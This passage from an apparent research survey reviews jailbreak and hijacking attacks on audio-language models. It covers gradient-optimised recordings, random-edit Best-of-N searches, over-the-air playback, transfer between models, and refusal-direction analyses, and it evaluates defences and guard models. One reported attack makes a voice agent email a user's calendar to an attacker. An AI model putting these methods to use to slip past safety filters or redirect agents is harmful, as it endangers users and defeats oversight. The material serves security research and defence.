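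Each test used the same recording ten times, which shows how reliably a successful recording works. On Qwen2-Audio, the standard version of the jailbreak succeeded in 83.6% of all trials and at least once on 90.0% of the requests, so recordings that worked at least once worked about 93% of the time on average. The average for successful Best-of-N recordings on Gemini 1.5 Flash was 15%. The models and requests differ, but the contrast makes sense because the optimisation makes the chosen answer likely.

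AudioHijack, published in April 2026, gives the attacker the most precise control. It assumes that a user submits a recording from someone else, such as a meeting or a song, and asks the model about it. The attacker has altered this recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. The altered sound makes the model output a sentence the attacker chose, which can contain a false claim, a malicious link or an instruction that the model then follows.

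Chen, Wang and colleagues tested ten target sentences on 13 open models, with 100 user requests each. On average, the exact target sentence appeared in 89% to 95% of the answers, depending on the type of behaviour, but in only 23% to 57% for SpeechGPT. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 audio tokens, while the other token-based models have more than 16,300, so an attacker has far fewer inputs to choose from.

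Three of the models could use tools such as web search and email. In the hardest test, the attack had to make a model read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. No speed or pitch edit could do this, but the attack succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox v5, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

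Gradients do not always lead to high success rates. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, optimised recordings to make SALMONN-7B produce hateful text in general. The attacker controls both the audio and a written request. The target y was a collection of 66 hateful sentences instead of one answer, and the researchers tested the recordings on 140 harmful written requests that the model normally declined. The best recording from 178 experiments succeeded on 65% of the requests in the category closest to those sentences, but recordings with a limit on audibility averaged between 14% and 18%. Unoptimised random noise reached 8%.

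### How well the change is hidden

These studies use different definitions of a hidden attack, and only some of them require a change that people can't hear.

AudioJailbreak hides the attacker's intention by starting from music, sound effects, harmless speech or sped-up speech. Chen, Song and colleagues set no effective limit on the size of the perturbation when they optimised it for a single request. They asked 30 people whether each clip contained a harmful instruction, a test that a strange-sounding clip can still pass. Listeners found no instruction in 90% of the attacks based on music or sound effects, and judged 65% of the sped-up ones unclear. They recognised 83% of the undisguised attacks as harmful.

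AdvWave leaves the request audible and disguises only the added noise, using a sound classifier to make it more like an everyday sound such as a car horn. Kang and colleagues report an average stealth score of 0.71 out of 1. The score gives equal weight to the noise level, the similarity of the spectrograms and a human rating, so the average could be 0.71 even with a human rating as low as 0.14. The published results for the three models don't list the human rating separately.

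Gupta and colleagues limited how far each sample could move from its original value. With samples scaled from −1 to 1, they could no longer hear the noise at a limit of 0.001. Their most effective attack of this kind used the strictest limit, 0.0001, which is about three of the smallest steps in a 16-bit recording. A perfect search would do at least as well with a looser limit, because a looser limit allows every perturbation that the strictest one does. The result therefore shows that the optimisation did not find the best perturbations, and that results from single runs depend partly on luck.

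AudioHijack shapes the perturbation to resemble the echo of a room. It divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with its own short filter, which starts out as a real impulse response h. The penalty then becomes

‖x′ − x ∗ h‖,

where x′ is the altered recording and x ∗ h is the original with ordinary reverberation. An attacker can hide more this way because people are used to the sound of rooms. The table compares this with two versions of the attack that simply add a signal to speech. The quality score is PESQ, as in the frequency-masking tests.

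| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Added signal, limit on each sample | 9.9 dB | 1.18 |
| Added signal, penalty on total energy | 22.2 dB | 2.23 |
| Filters that imitate reverberation | 29.3 dB | 3.16 |

The comparison favours the last method. For the filters, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the output with a reverberated copy of the original recording rather than the original. That is reasonable if the user never hears the original, but someone who knows it might notice the echo. These figures also come from formulas rather than listeners' ratings. Wu and Rajan measured almost the same quality score, 3.12, for Kenansville, although on different recordings. Optimisation can achieve far more than a simple edit with a similar amount of distortion, but the result does not automatically sound better.

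### Using one perturbation many times

A perturbation for one recording usually fails on others. When Chen, Song and colleagues optimised the sound to be played after a user's request for just one request, it worked on almost none of the others. To make it general, they minimised the average loss over several requests:

(1/K) · Σ L(M(uᵢ followed by x + δ), y), summed over K user requests uᵢ.

With five requests at a time, the sound worked on at least 73% of new requests on Qwen-Audio. AudioHijack uses the same idea with 100 example requests and adds a term that makes the model attend more to the altered audio. On Voxtral Mini, perturbations made for a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of new ones, depending on the category of behaviour. Training on many requests raised the success rate to more than 77% in every category, and the attention term added 1 to 14 percentage points.

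Gupta and colleagues tested whether a perturbation works with recordings it wasn't optimised on. They optimised one second of noise in front of four recordings and then put it in front of a fifth. The noise succeeded on 20% to 37% of 60 hateful requests, depending on the recording. A separate noise that they optimised on all five recordings succeeded on 40% when they sent it alone.

Chen, Song and colleagues ran 500 optimisation steps to make a perturbation for a single request and 10,000 to make a universal one. Once the universal perturbation is made, the attacker only needs to mix it with the recording of each new request. With Best-of-N, the attacker usually has to search again for each request, because settings that work on one rarely work on others.

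Altering only a short segment can work less well in long recordings. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to make Gemma 3n, a small open model, behave as if it could not hear the audio. This succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but only 58% in a ten-minute clip, for which computing the alteration took 107 minutes. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%.

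### Playback through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all change the sound, which may stop a finely tuned perturbation from working. Chen, Song and colleagues therefore passed the recording through several simulated rooms at each optimisation step and minimised the average loss. On Qwen-Audio, the sound played after a user's request never worked through the air without these simulations. With them, it worked at least once in ten tries for every request when the two loudspeakers stood on opposite sides of the phone, and for 70% of requests when they stood on the same side.

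They repeated the test at three distances with all eight models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models, again for the fixed refusal, not for harmful requests.

| Distance | Successful trials | Requests with at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66% to 84% | 94% to 100% |
| 2 metres | 40% to 68% | 40% to 92% |
| 3 metres | 22% to 44% | 30% to 70% |

The jailbreaks also worked when played aloud. At two metres, at least one succeeded for 88% of requests on Qwen-Audio. These tests took place in one room with ordinary background noise, so rates elsewhere could be quite different.

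Gupta and colleagues did not prepare their recordings for playback. Playing them from a loudspeaker and re-recording them with a phone lowered the success rate more than any other damage they tested, though many still worked. The main AudioHijack experiments send files directly to the model, which matches the paper's scenario of a user uploading a recording. They don't show whether the attack would work when the recording is played aloud in a room.

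### Attacks with only part of the model

Many audio-language models use a published encoder, often a version of Whisper's, with a language model that may be secret. An attacker who has only the encoder E can try to make one recording look like another to the language model by minimising

‖E(x + δ) − E(z)‖,

where z is a recording of whatever the attacker wants the model to hear. If the two outputs match, the language model receives the same input for both. This can't produce an effect that z itself wouldn't have, so it disguises a request without making the model more likely to comply. The second phase of AdvWave works in a similar way, but it needs the language model in the first phase to find out which tokens to aim for.

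An attacker might also try to match the embeddings of a written instruction instead of those of a recording. Chen, Wang and colleagues consider this unreliable because models represent sound and text in different regions of the embedding space.

Their tests show how much a shared encoder helps an attack transfer. They optimised recordings on open models, kept 50 successful ones for each type of behaviour, and sent them to three commercial voice agents. Recordings made with Phi-4-Multimodal worked 75% of the time on average on Microsoft's version of the same model. Recordings made with Voxtral Mini worked 72% of the time on Mistral's hosted version and 45% on the larger Voxtral Small, which has the same encoder but a different language model.

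The first two results are close to white-box attacks, since the developers had published the weights of these models or closely related ones. The third shows real transfer, but its success rates cover only recordings that had already worked on the open model. Attacks that aimed for a precise output transferred worst. On Voxtral Small, the recordings made the model refuse an ordinary request 65% of the time, but produce a chosen web link only 14% of the time.

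### Transfer from a surrogate model

Abdullah and colleagues reported in 2020 that audio attacks built with gradients almost never transfer to another model. Newer test results are largely the same when the models are unrelated and the attacker wants a particular output.

Chen, Song and colleagues used each of their eight models as a surrogate and tested the resulting jailbreaks on the others. The highest success rate from any surrogate was 1.8% on Qwen2-Audio, 3.3% on LLaSM (another open model) and 5.0% on the token-based SpeechGPT. Some other targets had much higher rates, up to 53.9% for BLSP. These high rates are unreliable because the researchers excluded every request that a target answered without an attack, which left few requests for the weaker models. The percentages imply that only 13 remained for BLSP and three for SALMONN.

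None of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4o-Audio. Attempts to force a fixed refusal worked at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of user requests, depending on the surrogate. But these recordings also contained a spoken instruction to give that refusal, so some of the success may come from the instruction rather than the perturbation. Sending the unaltered instruction to GPT-4o-Audio would separate the two effects. Kang and colleagues also found that recordings optimised on SpeechGPT rarely worked on GPT-4o's speech interface.

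Transfer is easier if the attacker only wants the model to make mistakes. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, published an attack of this kind in June 2026. Instead of changing the samples directly, they convert the speech into the features of WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. They change these features and use a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, to produce the new recording:

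x′ = V(E(x) + δ),

where E is WavLM and V is the vocoder. The size of δ can be at most 10% of the size of the original features. The gradients come from Whisper-small and push down the probability of the correct transcript. The researchers expected such changes to transfer better because different recognisers depend on similar features of speech.

On English audiobook recordings, the attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.8% to 75.4%. Some attacks that change the samples directly raised it further. One of them, Muting Whisper, which places the same short optimised sound before every recording, reached 99.5%. On models not used in the optimisation, the new attack did better. The same recordings gave word error rates of 53.0% on a large version of Whisper, 42.1% on a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% on one based on HuBERT, a similar network. Most of the older attacks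 had little effect on the last two.

People may no longer hear the original words in the altered recordings, because WavLM's features describe speech sounds and changing them can turn one sound into another. A recogniser that writes down the new sound would then be correct. The attack penalises jumpy features and excess energy above 6,000 hertz, but neither penalty measures whether the words survive. Converting speech to features and back can also introduce errors, which a test with δ = 0 would measure. Listeners' transcripts of the altered recordings would show how much of the high error rate comes from weaknesses in the recognisers.

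The older finding therefore holds for chosen outputs, but not for transcription errors in general. A perturbation that pushes a second model in a slightly different direction can miss the chosen sentence and still cause an error, because any wrong transcript counts as an error. Ordinary signal edits also transfer well between recognisers and need no surrogate model.

### Comparing the approaches

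No published study seems to compare all five approaches on the same models and requests. An asterisk in the table marks a finding from a study that did not test the neighbouring approaches in the same way, so the marked findings cannot be used to rank the approaches.

| | Fixed edit | Random edits | Guided search over settings | Transfer from a surrogate | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
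| **Access** | None | Visible answers | Visible answers | Weights of another model | Weights of the target |
| **Queries to the target** | 1 | Up to 7,200 for speech | At most 15 for Kenansville; not stated for AJailBench | 1 | 1, after hundreds or thousands of steps on a local copy |
| **Choice of output** | None | Any harmful answer | Any wrong transcript or non-refusal | Mostly errors; rarely a chosen sentence* | A chosen sentence or tool call* |
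| **Repeatability** | No shared test | Low: 15% on average* | No shared test | No shared test | High: about 93% on Qwen2-Audio* |
| **Reuse across recordings** | Easy to apply, but effects vary* | Poor: at most 4% of requests* | No shared test | No shared test | Good after training on several requests* |
| **Audibility** | From barely noticeable to obvious* | Often obvious* | Usually noticeable* | No shared test | From inaudible to obvious* |
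| **Transfer to other models** | Good for transcription errors, unpredictable for jailbreaks* | Hard requests tend to stay hard* | No shared test for jailbreaks | Good for errors, poor for chosen outputs* | Good only for closely related models* |

Qwen2-Audio would be the easiest model for a shared test because its weights are public and AJailBench, AdvWave, AudioJailbreak, AudioHijack and Qian and Li's re-run of Best-of-N all include it. Researchers could apply each approach to the same AdvBench requests, resend every successful recording ten times, and have one judge score all the answers.

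## What the edits change inside the model

A gradient attack optimizes changes to a recording to make a chosen answer more likely. Plain edits are not optimized this way, yet some still turn a refusal into a harmful answer while leaving the words intact. The four main explanations for this lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safety training covered little edited speech | Many kinds of unusual sound weaken refusals, even when the model gets every word right |
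| Recognition errors hide the harmful word | Success rises with the word error rate and disappears when the model gets every word right |
| The edit adds randomness | An edit helps on some requests and hurts on others, and successes are hard to repeat |
| The model acts on emotional cues | The same emotions, such as fear, work on most models, and edits without emotion do little |

### What the attack results already show

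A recognition error can prevent a refusal. If the language model receives a request about picking a lock as one about picking a clock, it has nothing to refuse. But the answer will be about clocks, and a judge that requires a harmful answer should not count it as a successful attack. For the attack to succeed, the error has to hide the harm and still leave enough of the request for a harmful answer.

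Heavy reverberation may work partly by causing words to be misheard. In tests by Roh and colleagues, the reverberations that garbled the most words also led to the most unsafe answers. Mishearing is a poor explanation for other results. When researchers tried 20 versions of each request on ten open models, mild edits roughly tripled the average success rate, although Whisper still transcribed about 98% of the words correctly. Mishearing also can't explain the results of *Acoustic Interference* (2026), in which recordings with harmless content but particular vocal qualities helped written jailbreaks succeed.

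For PJ-Break, Qian and Li removed requests with a word error rate of 5% or more. AdvBench requests average 12 words, so one wrong word in a typical request gives an error rate of about 8%. If the limit applied to each recording, most of the remaining recordings had perfect transcripts. But a correct transcript from a recogniser doesn't prove that Qwen2-Audio recognised the same words, which Qian and Li list as a remaining uncertainty.

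Randomness explains more of the Best-of-N results. Changes that help on some requests and hurt on others can leave the average success rate unchanged and still benefit an attacker who tries many versions. Qwen2-Audio shows this pattern in Jailbreak-AudioBench, where nearly every edit lowered the success rate when applied alone, but at least one of 32 combinations worked on almost half of the requests. Successful Best-of-N recordings are also unreliable when reused, which fits this explanation. The PJ-Break results don't fit it, because random changes are unlikely to make a panicked voice succeed so much more often than a neutral one on a single attempt.

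The evidence that these attacks work through emotional cues is weak. Among the emotional voices in the 2025 study by Feng and colleagues, sadness and disgust each produced the most harmful answers on three models, anger on two, and fear and happiness on one each. If models treated a frightened voice as a sign of a crisis, fear should have come first more often. On Qwen2-Audio, fearful speech led to harmful answers about as often as neutral speech. PJ-Break succeeded nearly as often on requests about illegal activities (10 of 17) as on self-harm requests (10 of 15), so its high success rate on self-harm requests is weak evidence of a response to distress.

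Gaps in safety training would explain why deliveries as different as whispering and shouting succeed on many of the same requests. However, this explanation does not predict whether an edit will raise or lower the success rate, because unfamiliar speech could also make a model refuse more often or answer less usefully.

### The refusal signal in the language model

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. For every position in the input, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals in text models depend largely on a single direction in these activations. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then take the difference:

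r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

How far an activation points along r is a measure of the refusal signal.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested where this signal matters in five open audio-language models. They removed the part of the activations that lies along r, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on

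G = log(P_refuse / P_comply),

where P_refuse is the total probability of openings such as "I'm sorry" and P_comply that of openings such as "Sure".

On Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 for harmful spoken requests, meaning a refusing opening was over 900 times as likely as a complying one. Removing the signal at layer 16 of 28 lowered G to −0.25, or roughly even odds. Removing a similar direction at the point where the audio enters the language model lowered G by only 0.01. A direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect on spoken ones. So in this model, refusals of spoken requests depend largely on what the language model learned from text, and an edit only has to change what the middle layers receive, without defeating a separate safeguard for audio.

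In the same model, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a sharp rise in the refusal signal between layers 20 and 26. Further training on either audio or text weakened the signal in those layers, even without an attack.

Two of Foo and Lee's results are reasons to read the studies below cautiously. At layer 8, the activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the difference barely changed G. A detectable difference in a layer may therefore have little effect on the answer. Weakening the refusal signal also doesn't always produce a harmful answer. Removing it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers on Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% on Voxtral Mini, 10% on Ultravox and none on DeSTA2.5-Audio.

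The direction r may also partly reflect how the requests were phrased. When Foo and Lee computed it with more natural harmless questions, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. They used only unedited synthetic speech, so their results show where an edit could act but do not show what edits do.

### Edited speech in the later layers

Cheng and colleagues used t-SNE to compare activations for edited and unedited recordings in Qwen2-Audio, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and SALMONN-7B. t-SNE plots each set of activations as a point in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar sets close together. Single edits rarely helped the attacker on Qwen2-Audio but often did on SALMONN-7B, with MiniCPM-o in between.

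In all three models, the audio encoder's outputs cluster mainly by type of edit. The outputs for two different requests with the same background noise tend to be closer together than those for one request with and without the noise. Qwen2-Audio therefore doesn't resist single edits by filtering them out in the encoder.

In Qwen2-Audio, the points then group by meaning from layer 8 onwards, and by layer 31 the edited versions lie close around the originals. The same change starts earlier in MiniCPM-o but remains incomplete, with the points still somewhat scattered at layer 27. In SALMONN-7B, the points still form separate groups by type of edit at layer 31.

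The later layers determine the answer, so if they receive nearly the same activations for an edited request as for the original, the model should refuse both. In SALMONN-7B, they receive different activations for each type of edit, and training on ordinary speech may not have prepared them for these. The maps therefore support the explanation based on gaps in training.

They are weak evidence, though. A t-SNE map can distort the distances between groups, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. SALMONN's underlying language model also had no safety training, so there may have been little refusal behaviour for an edit to weaken. Noisy recordings could form their own group on the map and still have as strong a refusal signal as clean ones, just as the visible difference at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni had almost no effect on refusals. Measuring the signal along r for each edit would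 be more informative, but nobody seems to have published such measurements for plain edits.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that combinations of edits may overwhelm the later layers of Qwen2-Audio, which would explain why the 32 combinations worked so much better than single edits. This is a guess, since having 32 attempts could also explain the difference.

### How panicked speech changes the refusal signal

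Qian and Li measured how changes in delivery affect the refusal signal in Qwen2-Audio, using a separate set of 200 examples. At layer 14, they compared the activations for each recording with the average for typical refusals. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.65 with emotional delivery. The size of this drop is hard to judge because the paper gives no similarity for requests that the model answers.

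They also measured the signal along a refusal direction. It averaged +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. Fast speech conveys little emotion, but it moved the signal about four fifths as far as panic did. This fits gaps in safety training better than a reaction to fear. However, the signal didn't determine whether an attack worked, since its average was negative for all three non-neutral deliveries, but each failed on at least 60% of requests in the main experiment.

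These figures show that delivery and the refusal signal change together, but not that the weaker signal causes the harmful answers. To investigate this, Qian and Li used activation patching, which replaces some activations during a run with activations from another run and checks whether the answer changes. They looked for a suitable place among the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one position in the input to another. They ranked the heads by

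I = AUC · |Δ|,

where AUC measures how well a head's activations separate harmful answers from refusals, and Δ is the change in similarity to typical refusals between neutral and panicked speech. Head 11 in layer 14 had the highest score, 0.81 · 0.27, or about 0.22.

Qian and Li then patched this head on the 40% of examples they had not used for the ranking. Restoring benign activations made harmful answers less frequent. A half-and-half mixture had an intermediate effect, and random replacements changed little.

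The paper calls the test exploratory because the ranking only identifies a promising head and doesn't establish statistical significance. The test also can't show that this head is the only one involved, or that other models work the same way. The paper describes the direction of each change but not how often it occurred, so readers can't judge how much of the attack the patch undid.

Two details in Qian and Li's paper raise further doubts. The fall from 0.92 to 0.65 equals the 0.27 reported for the winning head. If both figures come from the same measurement, the drop is probably larger than in a typical head, because the winning head was selected partly for its large drop. Qian and Li also count 28 layers with 28 heads each in Qwen2-Audio, but Cheng and colleagues show results for layer 31 of the same model.

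### Audio tokens and continuous features

Models that turn sound into discrete tokens might resist edits better, because small changes often leave the tokens the same. For JALMBench, Peng and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the last layer of three models for harmless, harmful and persuasively reworded requests in both text and speech.

LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio pass continuous features to the language model. On the map, LLaMA-Omni's harmful and harmless spoken requests form one group, while the written ones are clearly separate. This fits the model's much higher rate of harmful answers to speech. Qwen2-Audio keeps the types of spoken request apart, so continuous features don't necessarily cause the problem. GLM-4-Voice uses tokens instead, and its written and spoken requests overlap.

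Peng and colleagues conclude that the most promising design combines tokens with training on mixed text and speech. The evidence that tokens alone help is weak, because the three models also differ in their training and the maps include no edited recordings. In the benchmark's own attack tests, edits succeeded on 61% to 91% of requests for the three token-based models, compared with 34% for Qwen2-Audio and 12% for DiVA, which both use continuous features. Strong noise or a different speed probably changes many tokens at once, so the language model receives a sequence unlike those in its training.

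Even the close match between text and speech results in GLM-4-Voice is uncertain, because the paper reports two different rates of harmful answers for the same unedited speech, 19.5% and 26.4%. The rate for text is 18.7%.

### A gradient attack on the same model

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how AdvWave-P, a gradient attack, acts on Qwen2-Audio. The attack adds a faint optimised signal to the whole recording, which raised the success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. The researchers then removed one frequency band at a time from the added signal, without changing the speech.

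Removing any one of eight frequency bands with equal energy left a success rate between 7% and 16%, so the attack depends on a pattern that spans the whole spectrum. An echo or a change of speed contains no optimised pattern that could be broken this way. In an earlier test with bands of unequal energy, removing the highest band cut the success rate to 5.4%. That doesn't show that the attack depends mainly on high frequencies, because energy alone predicted the bands' ranking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). A finer division into 16 bands pointed to a narrow band just below 8,000 hertz, but this test had no matched control, so the result is inconclusive.

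Making the whole signal slightly quieter had almost no effect, but the comparison with removing a frequency band is less informative because the two edits differ in size even when they remove the same energy. Removing a band with an eighth of the energy changes the signal by √(1/8), or about 35% of its size. Lowering the volume to remove the same energy changes it by only 1 − √(7/8), or about 6%.

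Chen and colleagues also measured how far removing a band moved the activations in each layer. After adjusting for energy, they found that attacks were more likely to fail when the activations moved further, and that this link was stronger in deeper layers. Each one-unit increase on their scale multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.9 where the audio enters the language model and by about 2.5 at layer 30. Plain edits seem to behave differently in the same model, since maps by Cheng and colleagues show the traces of these edits fading in the later layers. The two studies used different measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

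The audit did not find a layer that causes the jailbreak. In a patching test on 12 requests, restoring the full attack's activations brought the jailbreak back only near the language model's input. Patching a single later layer may come too late, because other positions in the input have already processed the weakened signal in earlier layers.

### Which explanations survive

Gaps in safety training would explain the widest range of results, including the weaker refusal signal for fast speech and the separate groups in SALMONN-7B. Randomness is a good explanation for much of Best-of-N's success, and recognition errors probably contribute when reverberation or noise is heavy. A reaction to emotion is the least supported explanation, though it could matter for some models or topics.

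Foo and Lee's technique could provide a stronger test. They removed the refusal signal at layer 16, then added back each request's original value along r, which restored 95% of the lost margin between refusing and complying. For an edited recording, researchers could reset only the value along r to that of the unedited version. If the model then refused again, the edit must have worked by weakening the refusal signal. Asking the same model to transcribe the edited recording would show whether it had recognised the words.

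Nearly all of the internal evidence comes from open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, because these analyses require access to a model's activations. Much of it comes from one 2024 model, Qwen2-Audio. Even small models differ widely. Foo and Lee found that the same intervention produced harmful answers in 75% of cases on one model and none on another. It is therefore unclear how far these findings apply to large commercial voice models, whose activations outside researchers can't access.

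## Defences against edited recordings

A provider can change a recording before the model receives it, check the request or the answer with a second model, instruct or retrain the model, or limit how often a user can try. Most published defences target gradient attacks or reworded requests, so there is less evidence on how well they work against plain edits. A low attack success rate can also be misleading if the attacker in the test did not know about the defence.

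### Cleaning the recording

The simplest defences add faint noise to every recording, smooth the waveform, or lower the sampling rate. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, compared these methods with their own, which adds a fixed signal to the log-mel spectrogram of every recording. ALMGuard works like a gradient attack in reverse. The researchers applied three known attacks to 50 spoken harmful requests and optimised the signal δ to minimise

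L(M(S + m · δ), y),

where S is the spectrogram of an attacked recording, M is the model, y is a refusal, and L measures how unlikely that refusal is. The mask m limits the signal to 48 of the 128 frequency bands. To choose them, the researchers computed a score for each band f,

s_f = g_f(refusal) / g_f(transcription),

where g_f is the average size of the gradient in that band. A high score means that changing the band strongly affects refusals but hardly affects transcription. Without the mask, the signal raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%. With it, the rate was 8.7%.

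The table gives attack success rates. The first two columns are averages over four open models. AdvWave is a gradient attack, while persuasive rewording changes only the words of the request. The last two columns show AdvWave on LLaMA-Omni, with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and one who does.

| Defence | AdvWave | Persuasive rewording | LLaMA-Omni, attacker unaware | LLaMA-Omni, attacker aware |
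|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 41.2% | 78.1% | – |
| Added noise | 15.0% | 42.9% | 54.8% | 78.3% |
| Smoothing | 18.4% | 42.8% | 56.5% | 80.6% |
| Downsampling | 21.5% | 42.6% | 54.2% | 79.0% |
| ALMGuard | 4.6% | 36.0% | 2.9% | 66.2% |

An attacker who knows about the defence applies it at every step of the optimisation, so the finished recording works despite it. Against this attacker, noise, smoothing and downsampling give no protection, and ALMGuard gives only a little. Jin and colleagues did not test plain edits.

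### Why noise stops some attacks and not others

A gradient attack adjusts every sample until the chosen answer is very likely, so the finished recording lies near a minimum of the loss. If a defender adds random noise with variance σ² to each sample, the expected loss is approximately

L(x′) + (σ²/2) · Σ hᵢ,

where x′ is the attacked recording and hᵢ is the curvature of the loss for sample i. At a minimum no curvature is negative, so noise can only raise the expected loss, and a three-second clip contributes 48,000 terms to the sum. If the loss rises from 0.08 to 3, the probability of the chosen answer falls from 92% to 5%. An attacker who knows about the noise can look for a flatter minimum, where the same noise does less damage.

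Downsampling removes part of the optimised pattern. On Qwen2-Audio, a related attack mostly failed after losing any one of eight frequency bands.

Adding noise to a clip played at 1.5 times normal speed does not slow it down, and downsampling does not remove an echo. Because plain edits have no optimised pattern for noise to disrupt, noise may make a harmful answer either more or less likely. Against Best-of-N, random noise can even help the attacker a little, since it adds another random edit to each attempt. To remove an edit, the defender would have to identify and reverse it, which is fairly easy for volume but hard for reverberation.

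When Qian and Li added noise to recordings from their six-delivery attack on Qwen2-Audio, the attack success rate fell from 46.3% to 14.7%, which complicates this explanation. A panicked voice still sounds panicked through mild noise, so the defence can't have worked by removing the panic. The noise may have been another edit that lowers the attack success rate on this model, as most edits did in Jailbreak-AudioBench. The noise also made the model refuse 8.4% of harmless emotional recordings. On models such as SALMONN, where background noise helped the attacker, this defence could make attacks succeed more often.

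### Asking for a second recording

Zhang and colleagues built a detector to counter their inaudible low-frequency wave. It adds up the strength of each frequency over the whole clip, scales the results so that overall loudness doesn't matter, and checks whether this profile is closer to the average for clean recordings or for recordings with interference. If it flags the clip, it prompts the user to repeat the recording. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to rely only on what is clear and consistent in the two.

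Average accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean. The gain was smaller when the interference continued into the second recording, as it would if an attacker left its source running.

Suppressing low frequencies directly restored less accuracy than providing a clean second recording, so simple filtering may not prevent most of the damage. However, the comparison favours the second recording because it gives the model a copy that the attacker never altered.

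False alarms are a problem. The detector caught every emotion recording that contained the wave, but its precision of 81.3% implies that it also flagged about 23 of 100 clean ones. A version trained only on audiobooks would have flagged about 69. An unnecessary second recording usually did little harm, but forcing one for every clean clip lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on audio questions from 75% to 62%.

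Zhang and colleagues designed the detector around the same 5 to 20 hertz band as their attack and did not test it against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. The method also can't stop a jailbreak in which the user is the attacker, because the attacker would supply the second recording too.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. In their May 2026 comparison of ten open models, Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a Whisper-based classifier that checks each recording before it reaches the main model. The check takes about 0.14 seconds, and a blocked request gets a fixed refusal. They also tested giving the model a safety instruction along with the recording. The table shows average attack success rates, with the refusal rate for benign requests in the last row.

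| | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal attack | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Signal edits, 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Changed delivery or language, 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

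VoiceShield stopped nearly all literal attacks, which add explicit instructions to comply, but had almost no effect on attacks that changed the delivery. This is probably because it recognises jailbreak wording better than harmful requests, and a request in a new delivery contains no such wording.

Timing data from the same study support this. With VoiceShield in place, all ten models rejected 87 of the 200 unattacked requests, 100 of them harmful. VoiceShield blocked 46% of those 87, or about 40. Benign refusal rates rose by 9 to 17 points depending on the model, so perhaps 15 of the 40 were harmless. VoiceShield therefore blocked about 25 of the 100 harmful requests and let most through, even without an attack.

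Repeated attempts make this worse, because the attacker needs only one version that gets past both the guard and the model. Most versions in the delivery test were also translations, so the 44.1% doesn't show that a change of tone alone defeats the guard. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al.) found that text guards often rely on particular keywords and get much worse when the keywords change. If VoiceShield was trained mainly on English speech, a request in Korean would contain few of the cues it uses.

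A guard can also check the model's answer, so the sound of the request no longer matters. Peng and colleagues tested two such filters and three safety instructions on 12 models. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Defence | Unedited speech | Edits, 18 versions | Best-of-N, 600 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 0.4% | 11.2% | 37.8% |
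| Azure filter on answers | 12.6% | 38.2% | 42.0% |
| AdaShield instruction | 9.4% | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| FigStep instruction | 9.2% | 40.9% | 30.4% |
| JailbreakBench instruction | 11.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Llama Guard 3 was very effective on unedited speech and fairly effective on the 18 edited versions, but much less effective against Best-of-N. An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts is searching for the filter's mistakes as well as the model's. If a request produces 30 harmful answers and the filter has an independent 3% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through about 60% of the time. Some of the remaining successes may also be borderline answers that Llama Guard and the study's judge, GPT-4o, classify differently.

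Qian and Li designed Pro-Guard to defend against changes in delivery. It combines the risk in the wording, how unusual the voice sounds, and signs of risk in the model's response. On Qwen2-Audio, it lowered the success rate of their attack from 46.3% to 3.2% and refused 2.0% of 500 harmless emotional recordings. A simpler version that works without the model's internal scores lowered the success rate to 6.3% and refused 2.8% of the harmless recordings. When attackers adapted to the defence, the success rate rose to the low teens.

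These are pilot results from one model at one setting. The simpler version also uses Llama Guard 3, one of the study's three judges. Removing the wording check weakened Pro-Guard more than removing the voice check, so much of its success probably comes from recognising harmful words.

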